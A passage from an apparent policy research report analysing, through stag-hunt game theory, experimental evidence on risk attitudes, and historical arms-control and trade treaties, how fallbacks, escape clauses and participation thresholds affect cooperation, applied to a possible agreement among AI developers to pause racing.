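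Dal Bó and colleagues tested the effect of risk attitude without measuring it. In half of their sessions with 16 games, they paid students in lottery tickets. Each point was worth a 1 per cent chance of winning $35, so even a cautious student should have tried to get the most points on average. This hardly changed behaviour. Cooperation differed significantly between the two kinds of session in three of the 16 games in the first round, and in none by the last.

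The clearest positive result is in Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2004), *Measuring Strategic Uncertainty in Coordination Games*. They tested 174 students in Frankfurt and Barcelona and added data from 86 people at a meeting in Cologne, most of them members of Mensa, a society for people with high IQs. Each person chose repeatedly between a certain sum, from €1.50 to €15, and a chance of winning €15. In one series of choices, the chance was a lottery with a two-thirds probability of winning. In the others, a person won only if enough of the group also gave up the certain sum.

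In all three cities, people who took more risk in the lottery also took more risk in the coordination games. On average, someone who demanded €1.50 more to give up the lottery demanded about 85 cents more to give up the coordination game. The share of the group that had to join had a larger effect. In Frankfurt, people would accept about €4.50 less to give up the game when everyone else in the group had to join than when only a third of the others had to.

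Several features may explain why this experiment found an effect when others did not. It had more participants than the Magdeburg study and measured attitudes more finely, and nobody learned any results until they had made all their choices. But the lotteries and the games looked almost identical on screen, so some of the correlation might come from people giving similar answers to similar-looking questions.

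A partner's attitude to risk can matter as well as one's own. Buyukboyaci (2014), in *Risk attitudes and the stag-hunt game*, found that people's willingness to take the risky action depended on what they knew about their opponent's risk attitude. This is consistent with the example of the two developers, since a partner known to be cautious is less likely to cooperate.

Observing how people behave in similar situations may be enough for choosing partners. In *Dynamic investment and coordination in teams*, Gill, Prowse and Reddinger (2025) had 606 Purdue University students play seven stag hunts without telling them the results. Cooperating paid 70 if the other player also cooperated and 10 if not, while the payoff for holding back ranged from 20 to 60. Each student received a score for readiness to coordinate, based on how often they cooperated, with more weight on the games where cooperating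 was less risky.

The students then played a longer game in pairs. In each of three rounds, they could pay to increase the value of working together, and then chose between a joint task and a safe individual one. Pairs achieved the best possible result 43 per cent of the time. Pairs whose average score was one standard deviation higher were about 7 percentage points more likely to do so.

The score combines risk attitude with beliefs about others and perhaps other traits, so it does not explain why some people are readier to cooperate. Still, it suggests that small, early agreements could help AI developers judge whom to trust with a larger one. But a developer could deliberately behave well in the small agreement, and the students had no reason to do so.

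### Caution, pessimism and loss aversion

An observer who sees only that a developer refuses to cooperate cannot tell whether it is averse to risk or just pessimistic about its rival. In the original game, a risk-neutral developer that thinks its rival is 65 per cent likely to cooperate will refuse, and so will a risk-averse developer with square-root utility that thinks its rival is 80 per cent likely to cooperate.

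People's lottery choices show how they respond to known odds, which helps to separate their attitude to risk from their beliefs about what others will do. Heinemann and colleagues used each person's lottery choices to estimate what they must have believed about the group. Most people underestimated the chance of success when only a third of the others had to join, and overestimated it when two-thirds or all of them had to. If developers made the same mistake, they would be too confident in an agreement that needs every one of them.

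People may treat uncertainty about another person differently from uncertainty about a die. In Bolton, Feldhaus and Ockenfels's *Social Interaction Promotes Risk Taking in a Stag Hunt Game* (2016), people took more risk when the uncertainty came from another person. *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes* (Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues, 2022) therefore treats the attitude to other people's choices as a separate trait. To measure it, the paper compares the guaranteed sum people would accept instead of playing a game with the sum they would accept instead of lotteries with the same payoffs and known or unknown odds.

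Asking people about their attitude to risk can also change how cautiously they play. In *How Sensitive is Strategy Selection in Coordination Games?*, Berninghaus, Todorova and Vogt found that people chose the risk-dominant action more often when they had rated their own attitude to risk before playing. Al-Ubaydli and colleagues avoided this problem by having students play first.

A risk-averse party dislikes uncertainty even when all the possible outcomes are gains, whereas a *loss-averse* party gives extra weight to any outcome below some reference point, such as what it has now. *Noncooperative Human AI Agent Dynamics* (Waldner, Kungurtsev and Ashimosi, 2026) gives 2.25 as a typical value for this weight, so a loss of one unit feels about as bad as a gain of 2.25 units feels good.

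Suppose a developer is used to racing and takes P, which is 5, as its reference point. Cooperating is then a gamble between a gain of 4 and a loss of 5. The table leaves out other features of the model, such as the tendency to exaggerate small probabilities.

| How the party values payoffs | Critical belief, S = 0 | Critical belief, S = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Average payoff** | 71% | 33% |
| **Square root** | 86% | 40% |
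| **Losses below 5 count 2.25 times** | 85% | 53% |

The cautious (square-root) party and the loss-averse party are almost indistinguishable without protection, but with it the loss-averse party needs considerably more confidence than the cautious one, because it minds even the one unit of loss that the protection doesn't cover. Covering that last unit is therefore worth more to the loss-averse party.

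The reference point can move. If joint restraint lasted long enough for developers to regard a payoff of 9 as normal, they would count every other outcome as a loss. The factor of 2.25 would then apply equally to cooperating alone and to holding back, and the critical belief would fall back to 71 per cent. Loss aversion may therefore make an agreement harder to start than to continue.

### Can a company or a government be risk-averse?

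The experiments measured individuals, mostly students. A company has no single attitude to risk in this sense, but its circumstances can make it act as if it did.

Suppose a company needs a payoff of at least 4 to survive and cares about nothing else. In the original game, it will never cooperate unless it is certain that its rival will too, because holding back guarantees its survival and cooperating alone would ruin it. If protection raises S, the payoff from cooperating alone, to 4, the company survives in every case and no longer has to fear cooperating alone. A company that also cares only about survival but needs 8 will cooperate however unlikely its rival is to do the same, because holding back pays at most 7.

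A party's internal decision rules also affect how much confidence it needs to join an agreement. If a company's three directors have critical beliefs of 60, 71 and 86 per cent, the company needs 71 per cent confidence when a majority can commit it and 86 per cent when the decision must be unanimous. A government that needs the consent of a legislature may likewise appear more cautious than its leader is.

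The nearest experimental evidence about leaders comes from people who decide on someone else's behalf. In *Risk preferences, responsibility, and self-monitoring in a Stag Hunt* (2017), this responsibility seemed to amplify people's existing attitudes to risk, making cautious people choose more cautiously and bold people more boldly. If heads of companies and governments react the same way, they could differ from one another more than students do. But being responsible for one other player in a laboratory is very different from being responsible for a company or a country.

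### When holding back is the bigger gamble

So far, caution has always made cooperation harder, because holding back from cooperating was the safer choice. That may not hold for AI, since racing could end in disaster for everyone.

Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, worth 0 to both parties, whenever at least one of them holds back, and that the other payoffs are high enough to keep the averages at 7, 5 and 0. A risk-neutral party's critical belief is still 71 per cent. The square-root party's falls from 86 to 76 per cent, because holding back no longer guarantees a payoff of 5. If the chance of catastrophe were above about 28 per cent, the square-root party would be more willing to cooperate than the risk-neutral one.

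Protection makes this reversal happen sooner. If it raises the average S to 4 and the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent, the cautious party needs 25 per cent confidence, while the risk-neutral one needs 33 per cent. Protection removes much of the extra danger of cooperating alone, though it cannot prevent the catastrophe. The party would face the remaining danger even if it held back.

The effect of caution depends on which catastrophe a party fears. In one example in *The Manhattan Trap*, the United States fears a Chinese superintelligence more than its own. A government with that fear risks catastrophe if it cooperates when its rival does not, so greater caution makes it less willing to stop. Two equally cautious governments could therefore respond to the same proposal in opposite ways if one mainly feared losing control of AI and the other mainly feared losing the race.

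## What did hedges and exits do in arms control?

Governments have negotiated limits on weapons for more than a century, and they have seldom accepted one without keeping a fallback. Four cases are documented well enough to trace who asked for the fallback and how it affected the agreement.

### Battleships, 1936–1938

In March 1936 Britain, the United States and France signed the Second London Naval Treaty, which limited new battleships to 35,000 tons and 14-inch guns. Japan had left the conference two months earlier and was not bound by these limits, so the signatories added an "escalator clause". The encyclopaedia article *Second London Naval Treaty* explains that a member could exceed the limits if an outside power did so and the member's national security required it. Navy General Board, a naval history site, describes the clause as a hedge by the democracies, which lacked the evidence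 to accuse anyone of cheating.

An earlier naval treaty, signed in 1930, had a similar clause, which members used in the summer of 1936. Britain announced that July that it would keep 40,000 tons of over-age destroyers beyond the 150,000 tons the treaty allowed. Its reason, according to Time's *Japan Sub Sea Lord*, was Germany's new navy. Japan, still a party to the treaty, replied that it would exceed its own limits by 15,598 tons of submarines and 11,059 tons of destroyers, as the Press Association's *Old Naval Vessels* reported. Britain's response to Germany, which was outside the treaty, therefore led another treaty member to keep more ships.

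By early 1938 the Western powers suspected that Japan was building battleships far above 35,000 tons, and Japan refused to say whether it was. The United States gave notice on 1 April that it would use the clause. The Press Association's *Navy Strength* reported that France would stay at 35,000 tons unless another European power went higher, and that Japanese naval circles expected to have to build bigger ships if the Americans did. American plans cannot have been the reason for Japan's bigger ships, because Japan had begun building the *Yamato*, a battleship of more than 60,000 tons, the previous November.

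The members then agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. So the clause led to a higher limit without ending the treaty, which lasted until war broke out in September 1939.

Britain made less use of its rights. The treaty would have let it put larger guns on its new King George V battleships, as the Americans did with their North Carolina class. It kept to 14 inches because changing the design would have delayed ships it wanted urgently, so the right to escalate was of little use to it.

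### The test ban of 1963

The first long pause in nuclear testing rested on a conditional commitment. In March 1958 the Soviet Union said it would stop testing if nobody else tested, and President Eisenhower suspended American tests from the end of October. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union then went nearly three years without a full-scale test explosion, while talks on a permanent ban stalled over verification. In September 1961 the Soviet Union resumed testing in the atmosphere, in a long series of tests that it had evidently prepared in advance. The United States was not ready to resume atmospheric tests until the following April.

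The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground. This exemption removed the need for the on-site inspections that worried Moscow, as the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains. It also suited the U.S. Joint Chiefs of Staff, who had rejected a complete ban unless it provided for adequate inspections and allowed tests too small to detect, according to the State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*.

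The Joint Chiefs still feared that the treaty would create "euphoria" and cause the country to lower its guard. According to Medalia (2009), *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a study for the US Congress, they made their support conditional on four safeguards that the United States could carry out on its own without breaking the treaty: an aggressive programme of underground tests, modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, readiness to resume atmospheric tests promptly, and better monitoring of Soviet and Chinese activity.

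Readiness to resume atmospheric testing was almost purely cooperator's protection. It would have been useless to a country that had never stopped, and it shortened the kind of delay that the United States had suffered in 1961. Monitoring helped in the same way, by cutting the time between a violation and a response. The underground programme, by contrast, made the treaty easier to keep whatever the Soviet Union did, because most of the work on new weapons could continue.

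President Kennedy promised the safeguards in a letter to Senate leaders on 10 September. Medalia thinks the letter was important in winning over Everett Dirksen, the Republican leader, and with him the Senate. The Senate approved the treaty two weeks later by 80 votes to 19.

The drawback was that the treaty did little to slow the arms race. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, calls the treaty a success for public health because it ended atmospheric testing by the superpowers, but concludes that it also helped them develop weapons by making underground tests routine. Carl Walske, a Pentagon official, told Congress in 1971 that the Poseidon and Minuteman III missiles would have been at best a fraction as effective against defended targets without the tests conducted since 1963.

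The United States gradually let one of the safeguards lapse, because keeping people and equipment ready for atmospheric tests was expensive and underground tests had made atmospheric ones less important. President Ford reduced the requirement to a "basic capability" in 1976, and Congress stopped funding even that in 1993. A fallback may therefore matter most at the start of an agreement, when neither side knows whether the other will keep to it.

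### The comprehensive ban of 1996

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, would also ban underground tests, the most valuable fallback of 1963. Its American supporters tried to make up for this loss, and President Clinton made his support conditional on six safeguards. The most important was *stockpile stewardship*, a programme that uses experiments and computer simulations instead of nuclear explosions to keep existing warheads reliable. Others preserved the laboratories and the ability to resume testing, and improved monitoring and intelligence.

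The sixth safeguard relied on the treaty's exit clause, which lets a country withdraw if extraordinary events endanger its supreme interests. The secretaries of defense and energy would have to certify every year that American weapons were safe and reliable. If they could not, and the president decided that tests were necessary, the United States would withdraw.

The Joint Chiefs supported the treaty with this package. In October 1999 Democratic senators proposed writing the safeguards into the resolution of ratification, which would bind future presidents in a way that Clinton's promise did not. The Senate agreed by unanimous consent. Even Jesse Helms, a leader of the opposition, had no objection. But the treaty then failed, with 48 votes for and 51 against, short of the 67 it needed.

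The safeguards did not resolve the opponents' main objections. Medalia lists three: other countries could test without detection, strong American forces discourage allies from acquiring their own weapons, and only a test can prove that a weapon works. Senators who believed the third would not accept stewardship as a substitute for testing. Opponents also doubted that governments would keep paying for the safeguards. Congress spent $68.9 billion on stewardship between 1996 and 2008, slightly more than presidents had requested, but in 2009 a congressional commission found that recent funding for the safeguards had been inadequate. Avramopoulos's insurance has the same problem, because it reassures only parties that expect the insurer to pay.

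Another fallback in the treaty has worked very differently. The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states with nuclear reactors have all ratified it. Britain, Russia and China insisted on including India, Pakistan and Israel because they did not want those three left free to test. This conditional commitment protects cooperators almost completely, because the treaty cannot bind any of the 44 while another stays out. But it also gives each of the 44 a veto. If each were 95 per cent certain to ratify and decided independently, the chance of all 44 ratifying would be about 10 per cent. For an even chance, each would have to be more than 98 per cent certain to ratify.

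By June 2009, 148 countries had ratified, but nine of the 44 had not, including the United States and China. Indonesia has since ratified, but Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, so the number of missing ratifications was back to nine.

In the meantime, restraint has depended on a moratorium, which is a much weaker promise. Congress imposed a nine-month moratorium on American tests in 1992, and the United States had still not tested when Medalia wrote 17 years later. Stewardship, which Congress set up in 1993, probably did more to sustain the moratorium than to win votes for the treaty, since it reduced what the country lost by not testing. But a moratorium is easy to abandon, and the United States now alleges that China has resumed testing. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that American and Chinese officials have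 met quietly this year to discuss this.

### New START after February 2026

New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers each. They used its only extension in 2021, so it had to expire on 5 February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Proposes One-Year New START Extension* reports that in September 2025 President Putin offered to keep the limits for one year if the United States did the same. The offer needed no ratification or inspectors.

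President Trump first called Putin's offer to extend New START's deployment limits for one year a good idea. In January he said of the treaty, "If it expires, it expires", and predicted a better agreement, probably with more countries, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump on New START* (2026). On the day the treaty expired, he called for a new, modernised one. The Cyprus Mail's *Trump rejects Putin offer of one-year extension of New START deployment limits* (2026) treats this as a refusal, while Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reports that Washington never formally answered the offer.

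Some American opponents of New START argued that its limits left the country with too few weapons to deter Russia and China together. Joint restraint with Russia alone was worth less to them than in 2010. The prospect of a better treaty also made the offer easier to turn down, so it acted as an outside alternative in the game even though no such treaty existed.

The Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament on 11 February that Russia would stay within the limits only as long as the United States did, and that remains Russia's stated position. In August the Pentagon was preparing guidance that would put less emphasis on destroying an enemy's nuclear forces. The change could weaken the case for a larger American strategic arsenal, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026) points out, though it would also give a bigger role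 to shorter-range weapons.

On 19 November the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their statement set out no steps towards limits. The next day Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to expect formal arms control talks, according to Kommersant's *Рябков* (2026).

*The 700 Club* (Lewis, 2026) proposes a low-regret minimum commitment for the United States, Russia and China. Each would promise to keep no more than 700 deployed long-range missiles and bombers as long as the other two did the same. The United States last reported 659 and Russia 540, both in September 2022, and Lewis puts China at about 492, or 642 if it loaded every launcher. None of them would have to dismantle anything, and they could check each other's numbers by satellite. The pledge would not stop China from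 catching up in warheads, but Lewis thinks it would allow more time for talks. Agreement may be harder to reach than it looks. Moscow refused a similar American pledge in 2009, partly because only a ratified treaty could admit foreign inspectors, although Lewis's version would not need inspectors.

### How one side's hedge alarms the other

Both countries also keep stored warheads as a hedge and could load them onto existing missiles. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States could raise the number of warheads on its land-based missiles from 400 to as many as 800, though slowly and at considerable expense. Russia could add hundreds of warheads to its missiles and bombers, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026).

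Each country can see its own stored warheads as insurance and the other's as a threat. The day after New START expired, an American official pointed out in Geneva that the president could order the use of this spare capacity. Three days earlier, Rose Gottemoeller, who had negotiated the treaty for the United States, had warned senators that Russia might win a race to load warheads.

The earlier stag hunt shows how such a hedge can backfire. Suppose the hedge raises its owner's payoff from cooperating alone from 0 to 3. It also lets the owner build up weapons faster if it abandons the agreement, so a partner left cooperating alone gets −2 instead of 0. The owner's critical belief falls from 71 to 50 per cent, but the partner's rises to 78 per cent. If each thinks the other is 75 per cent likely to cooperate, the owner is now willing to cooperate, but the partner, which was willing before the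 owner acquired the hedge, no longer is.

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) asks how a state can reassure a nervous partner. He calls a state trustworthy if it would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Other states cannot observe this directly, but a state can show it by making a concession that an untrustworthy state would be unwilling to make. Kydd applies the argument to the end of the Cold War, when the Soviet Union under Gorbachev accepted the elimination of a whole class of missiles and announced large cuts to its army. These concessions were convincing because they made a Soviet attack harder. They would have reassured the West much less if the Soviet Union had kept the same forces in reserve.

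A convincing concession may have to be large. Suppose two parties carry out an agreement in two stages, and one is tempted to cheat, with T = 10 and the other payoffs as before. Its partner cooperates in the first stage, and in the second only if the tempted party cooperated in the first. The tempted party does better by cooperating first and cheating later, unless the first stage accounts for more than five-sixths of everything at stake. Small steps limit the damage from cheating, as Jervis argued, but a party that plans to cheat later can still cooperate in the early ones.

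Hedges have a similar drawback, because the less a party risks by cooperating, the less its partner can learn from seeing it cooperate. But partners can accept some hedges more easily than others. Better monitoring threatens nobody who intends to comply. Readiness to test a weapon gives a country no immediate advantage in a war, while warheads it can load quickly do.

Inspectors have to see enough to confirm that a state is complying, but what they see may also help a rival attack it. Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if no level of inspection is both informative enough and safe enough, states keep arming even though a limit would save them all money. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers in the Cold War.

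An invented example shows how narrow the range of acceptable inspection can be. A state gets a payoff of 9 if it complies, 13 if it cheats undetected, and 5 if inspectors catch it, because its partner then stops complying too. The state does better by complying if the chance of detection is above 50 per cent. Suppose this chance equals the share of its sites that the state opens to inspectors, and that opening sites lowers its payoff proportionally, by 6 units if it opens them all. With no agreement it would get 5, so it will accept a loss of at most 4 units, which means opening at most 67 per cent of its sites. An agreement is therefore possible if inspectors see between 50 and 67 per cent of the sites. If the state got 17 instead of 13 from undetected cheating, that range would disappear.

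A hedge, such as a stock of spare warheads, can reduce the number of inspections needed to deter cheating. If the victim can recover quickly, the cheater gains less before the victim catches up. So although spare warheads alarm a rival, they can also make up for what inspectors are not allowed to see.

The 1963 treaty avoided the problem by banning only what outsiders could detect, and Lewis's proposal would do the same by counting launchers rather than warheads. But competition can continue in whatever the agreement leaves out.

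### Would the outcomes have been the same without the fallbacks?

Politicians mostly demand fallbacks when they already doubt an agreement, so comparing treaties that have fallbacks with treaties that don't can be misleading. Suppose some treaties have a 90 per cent chance of ratification and others have a 40 per cent chance. Negotiators add fallbacks only to the doubtful ones, which raises their chance to 60 per cent. Treaties with fallbacks would still do worse by 30 percentage points, even though the fallbacks had helped by 20. The comparison can also make fallbacks look more effective than they are, if negotiators drop hopeless treaties before anyone drafts a fallback for them.

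US Senate votes on nuclear testing treaties do not offer even this comparison, because every treaty came with safeguards. The Senate approved the 1963 treaty 80 to 19 and two treaties limiting the size of underground explosions 98 to 0 in 1990, then rejected the comprehensive ban in 1999. Safeguards cannot explain why the results differed. It is more useful to ask what each case would have looked like if its fallback had made no difference.

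| Fallback | If it had made no difference | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| **1936: escalator clause** | The three powers would have signed without it and still agreed on a new limit in 1938 | They included it because Japan was outside, and used it to raise the limit |
| **1963: safeguards** | At least 66 senators would have approved the treaty without them | The Joint Chiefs and Dirksen gave their support after receiving assurances |
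| **1999: safeguards** | The Senate would have rejected the treaty anyway | Senators accepted the safeguards unanimously and rejected the treaty |
| **1996: 44-state rule** | The treaty would still not be in force without it | Far more than 44 countries have ratified, but not all of the named ones |
| **2026: voluntary limits** | Both countries would have stayed near the old limits anyway | Russia says it is keeping them, but the two no longer exchange figures |

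The evidence that a fallback helped is strongest for the 1963 test ban treaty. The treaty had 14 votes to spare, so the safeguards were decisive only if at least 15 of its 80 supporters would have voted against it without them. This is plausible, given Dirksen's influence and the weight senators gave to the Joint Chiefs. But the Chiefs had a reason to exaggerate their doubts, because conditional support brought them laboratories and tests that unconditional support would not have.

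The escalator clause probably made a difference too. Without it, the members would have had to choose in 1938 between leaving the treaty and accepting smaller ships than Japan's. But they raised the limit as soon as it constrained them, so the clause did more to keep the treaty in force than to restrain shipbuilding.

In 1999 the safeguards failed to win enough Senate votes for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which fell 19 short. They may have won some, since the Joint Chiefs might otherwise have opposed the treaty. The rule that 44 specific states must ratify the treaty before it takes effect almost certainly made the outcome worse. With a lower threshold, the treaty could have come into force among the countries that had ratified it, although some of them might not have wanted to be bound by it unless their rivals were too.

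It is too early to judge the voluntary limits. Loading more warheads takes money and time, so both countries may stay near the old levels for reasons unrelated to Putin's offer. Better evidence would be a case where one country was ready to expand but held back because the other was still complying.

### What is different about AI?

AI leaves much less time for a hedge to work. A battleship took years to build, and the Federation of American Scientists expects that reloading 50 empty American missile silos would take several years. The race in Gan's model lasts 18 months. A developer that discovered cheating after six months might already be too far behind to recover, as Britain was with its guns. Its hedge would have to work almost at once to be useful, but a developer that could restart at full speed overnight would alarm a rival more than one that needed a year.

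AI capability is also harder to measure. Satellites can photograph missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its chips are doing, and better software can make the same chips more productive. Inspectors might need to see training code or the models themselves. This would make Coe and Vaynman's problem worse, because an inspector with access to a model, unlike one examining a missile, might be able to leave with a copy. An agreement could instead limit something easier to observe, such as very large training runs, but developers would then probably put more effort into getting better results from smaller ones, much as the superpowers moved their nuclear tests underground.

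Finally, governments in all four cases owned the ships and warheads and could order their own laboratories to stay ready, whereas private companies hold most of the leading AI capability. A company that paused would have to keep paying for its researchers and chips with less to sell, and some of its staff might leave for competitors that had not paused. It could also rent out its chips and then have no hedge when it needed one. A government that wanted something like the laboratory safeguard of 1963 would probably have to pay for it. The government would also need to control when the company could restart, because otherwise the public would be paying to keep the company ready to break the agreement.

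## Do treaties with escape clauses attract more members and hold better?

A handful of arms control treaties is too small a sample to show whether fallbacks usually help. Governments have signed enough agreements on trade and human rights for statistical comparisons, and many of these contain escape clauses. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) explains why governments want such clauses and why using one should carry a penalty.

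### What should an escape cost?

In their model, two governments have agreed to keep tariffs low. Each would gain in the short run by raising its tariffs, as in a prisoner's dilemma, and refrains only because the other would respond by raising its own permanently. But occasionally an unforeseeable shock, such as a surge of imports, makes domestic firms press much harder for protection. If the shock is severe enough, the government breaks the agreement, and cooperation ends even though both sides might have liked to resume it a year later.

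An escape clause lets a government hit by a shock raise tariffs for a while if it accepts a penalty, such as cutting tariffs on other goods. The other government does not retaliate, and cooperation resumes when the shock has passed.

Suppose each government gets 9 units a year while the agreement lasts and 5 after it collapses, and counts each year's payoff as worth 20 per cent less than the previous year's. Preserving the agreement is then worth 16 units in future payoffs. A government gains 1 unit by raising tariffs in an ordinary year and 20 by raising them in a crisis.

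| Penalty for escaping | Ordinary year | Crisis year |
|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | Uses the clause | Uses the clause |
| **6** | Keeps tariffs low | Uses the clause, then returns |
| **18** | Keeps tariffs low | Breaks the agreement |
| **No clause** | Keeps tariffs low | Breaks the agreement |

With a penalty of 0.5, both governments escape every year and the promise is worthless. With a penalty of 18, a government in crisis would rather give up the 16 units of future cooperation than pay, so the clause protects nobody. A penalty between 1 and 16 keeps tariffs low in ordinary years and the agreement alive in a crisis. (The example ignores the fact that frequent escapes make the agreement itself less valuable, which lowers the upper limit.)

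A government that wants the agreement to continue will pay the penalty voluntarily, so no court has to collect it. An international body only has to confirm that the government paid.

Rosendorff and Milner find examples of both mistakes in exchange-rate agreements. The Bretton Woods system, which fixed exchange rates after the Second World War, let a country devalue in a "fundamental disequilibrium". The term was so vague that countries used it often. Europe's Exchange Rate Mechanism became stricter about devaluations as its members moved towards a common currency, and Britain and Italy left in 1992.

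Countries also tend to choose the escape clause that is easiest to use. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the forerunner of the World Trade Organization (WTO), a country that used the main escape clause had to compensate exporters or accept retaliation. Members used it 150 times between 1950 and 1994. The anti-dumping rules, which allow extra duties on goods that foreigners sell at unfairly low prices, required no compensation, and countries used them more than 2,000 times after 1970. When governments set up the WTO, they made the main clause easier to use by ruling out retaliation for the first three years. If an AI agreement had a strict emergency clause and a loose exemption for safety research, developers could likewise rely mostly on the exemption.

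In this model, a government that uses the escape clause gets T minus the penalty, while its partner, which is still cooperating, gets S. The clause therefore doesn't protect the cooperator, but the partner tolerates it because it may need the same relief later. A clause that let a developer resume work because a rival had cheated would protect the cooperator by raising S, like the escalator clause of 1936. Research on trade and human rights offers little evidence about clauses of this kind.

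The model also assumes that cooperation can resume where it left off. A government can lower a tariff again, but a developer that used a three-month escape to train a much stronger AI model would still have it afterwards.

### How common are exits?

Koremenos (2016), in *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, found escape clauses in 19 per cent of a random sample of international agreements and withdrawal clauses, which let a member leave for good, in 70 per cent. Only 13 agreements, about 6 per cent, had no escape clause, withdrawal clause or expiry date.

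The sample contains 234 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, according to *(Re)discovering the continent*, another chapter of the same book. More than 80 per cent of the economic agreements expire on a set date, compared with just over half of the environmental ones. In an earlier paper, Koremenos found that states are more likely to set an expiry date when they are less certain of the future or more averse to risk, and less likely when doing so is costly.

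All the agreements in the sample had entered into force, so the figures show that governments usually keep a way out, but not whether agreements without one are less likely to enter into force.

### Do more countries join?

The WTO's anti-dumping rules are an escape clause that a country can use only if it has its own laws and procedures for applying them. *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?* (Kucik and Reinhardt, 2008) found that countries with such laws and procedures were more likely to join the WTO. This is probably the best evidence that an escape clause attracts members, because other countries faced the same treaty but could not use the clause. However, a government that plans to open its markets has reasons both to join and to pass an anti-dumping law, so those plans may explain some of the association.

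A way out may also shorten negotiations. *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found that agreements without an expiry date took twice as long to negotiate as those that had one or were short-term for other reasons. Negotiators have less reason to fight over terms that will lapse in a few years. However, governments may choose expiry dates for simpler agreements, which would take less time anyway.

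Withdrawal clauses could attract members by letting a nervous country leave and by requiring others to give notice first. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) notes that long notice periods should make sudden, opportunistic exits less likely, but that researchers knew little about whether they attract more signatories.

### Waiting until enough others have joined

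A *minimum participation clause* keeps a treaty from taking effect until enough countries have ratified it. This is a conditional commitment between states.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. To take effect, it needed ratification by at least 11 countries or regional organisations that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption. It met this threshold in time to take effect in January 1989, less than 16 months after the signing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which 44 named states must all ratify, is still not in force.

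A threshold that any large enough group of states can meet is much easier to reach than one that requires every state on a list. Suppose ten equally large countries are each 90 per cent likely to ratify and decide independently. There is a 35 per cent chance that all ten ratify, but a 99 per cent chance that at least seven do. With a threshold of seven, however, up to three countries can hope to stay out and still benefit. The same temptation made refunds less effective in experiments.

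The protocol reduced this temptation by restricting trade. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members, and later some products containing them, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. In the original stag hunt, a ban that took 2 units from a party that held back alone would lower T from 7 to 5 and the critical belief from 71 to 56 per cent.

The protocol had other advantages. Developing countries got ten extra years to comply and, from 1990, a fund that helped them pay for it. A few companies made most of the world's CFCs, and they were able to develop substitutes. The US government, whose country was one of the largest consumers, estimated that cutting CFCs would be worthwhile for Americans even if no other country did so. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol. The participation clause cannot explain most of the growth in membership,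 because it stopped protecting anyone once the treaty took effect.

An AI pause could likewise begin once developers with, say, 90 per cent of frontier computing power had joined. But any company with more than 10 per cent could then block the pause by staying out, just as it could if the agreement required it by name to join. Countries could copy the trade measures by refusing to sell advanced chips to developers that stayed out, provided the chip-making countries took part.

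### Do members promise more?

In *The politics of trade agreement design*, Baccini, Dür and Elsig (2015) studied 587 preferential trade agreements, signed between 1945 and 2009, in which members lower trade barriers for each other. They measured an agreement's depth by counting how many of 48 provisions it contained, such as rules that open services markets, and its flexibility by counting four kinds of escape.

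Deeper agreements were more flexible. After the researchers allowed for members' wealth, trade and political systems, the deepest agreements were 63 percentage points more likely than the shallowest to contain all four escapes. They also gave members about eight more years to phase in tariff cuts.

Agreements with more escapes also had more restrictions on using them, such as allowing an escape only during a transition period. This is partly automatic, since an agreement without escapes has nothing to restrict, but the pattern also held among agreements that had escapes. It fits Rosendorff and Milner's view that governments want the use of an escape to carry some penalty.

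There are at least two explanations for the link between depth and flexibility. Governments may be willing to promise more because they can escape, or deeper agreements may threaten more industries, which then lobby for ways around them. Baccini and colleagues did not test which explanation is right, but they think negotiators usually settle the depth first. If so, the escape clauses may weaken some of the agreement's promises.

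Kucik and Reinhardt's work supports the first explanation. As Baccini and colleagues report, countries with an anti-dumping mechanism accepted lower caps on their tariffs when they joined the trade system, and then kept to them.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom raised a more basic objection in 1996, arguing that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little of them. They defined a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Suppose a treaty caps a country's tariffs at 10 per cent when the country already planned to charge 8. The country complies and changes nothing. If the cap were 4 per cent and the country reduced its tariffs to 5, it would be in breach, even though the treaty would have changed its policy more. Downs and colleagues concluded that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, because members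 gain more by breaking them.

The trade data only partly answer this objection. Baccini and colleagues counted the requirements written into agreements, and a country may already have met many of them. Kucik and Reinhardt's evidence on tariffs is closer to what governments do, but a country can cut its tariffs and offset the cut with anti-dumping duties.

Even the Montreal Protocol is open to the objection. The economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued in 1997 that the cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s were consistent with what countries would have done voluntarily. Their argument is less plausible for the almost complete phase-out that followed, which included many developing countries that needed money to take part. But substitutes would probably have reduced CFC use somewhat without any treaty.

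### Do members keep their word?

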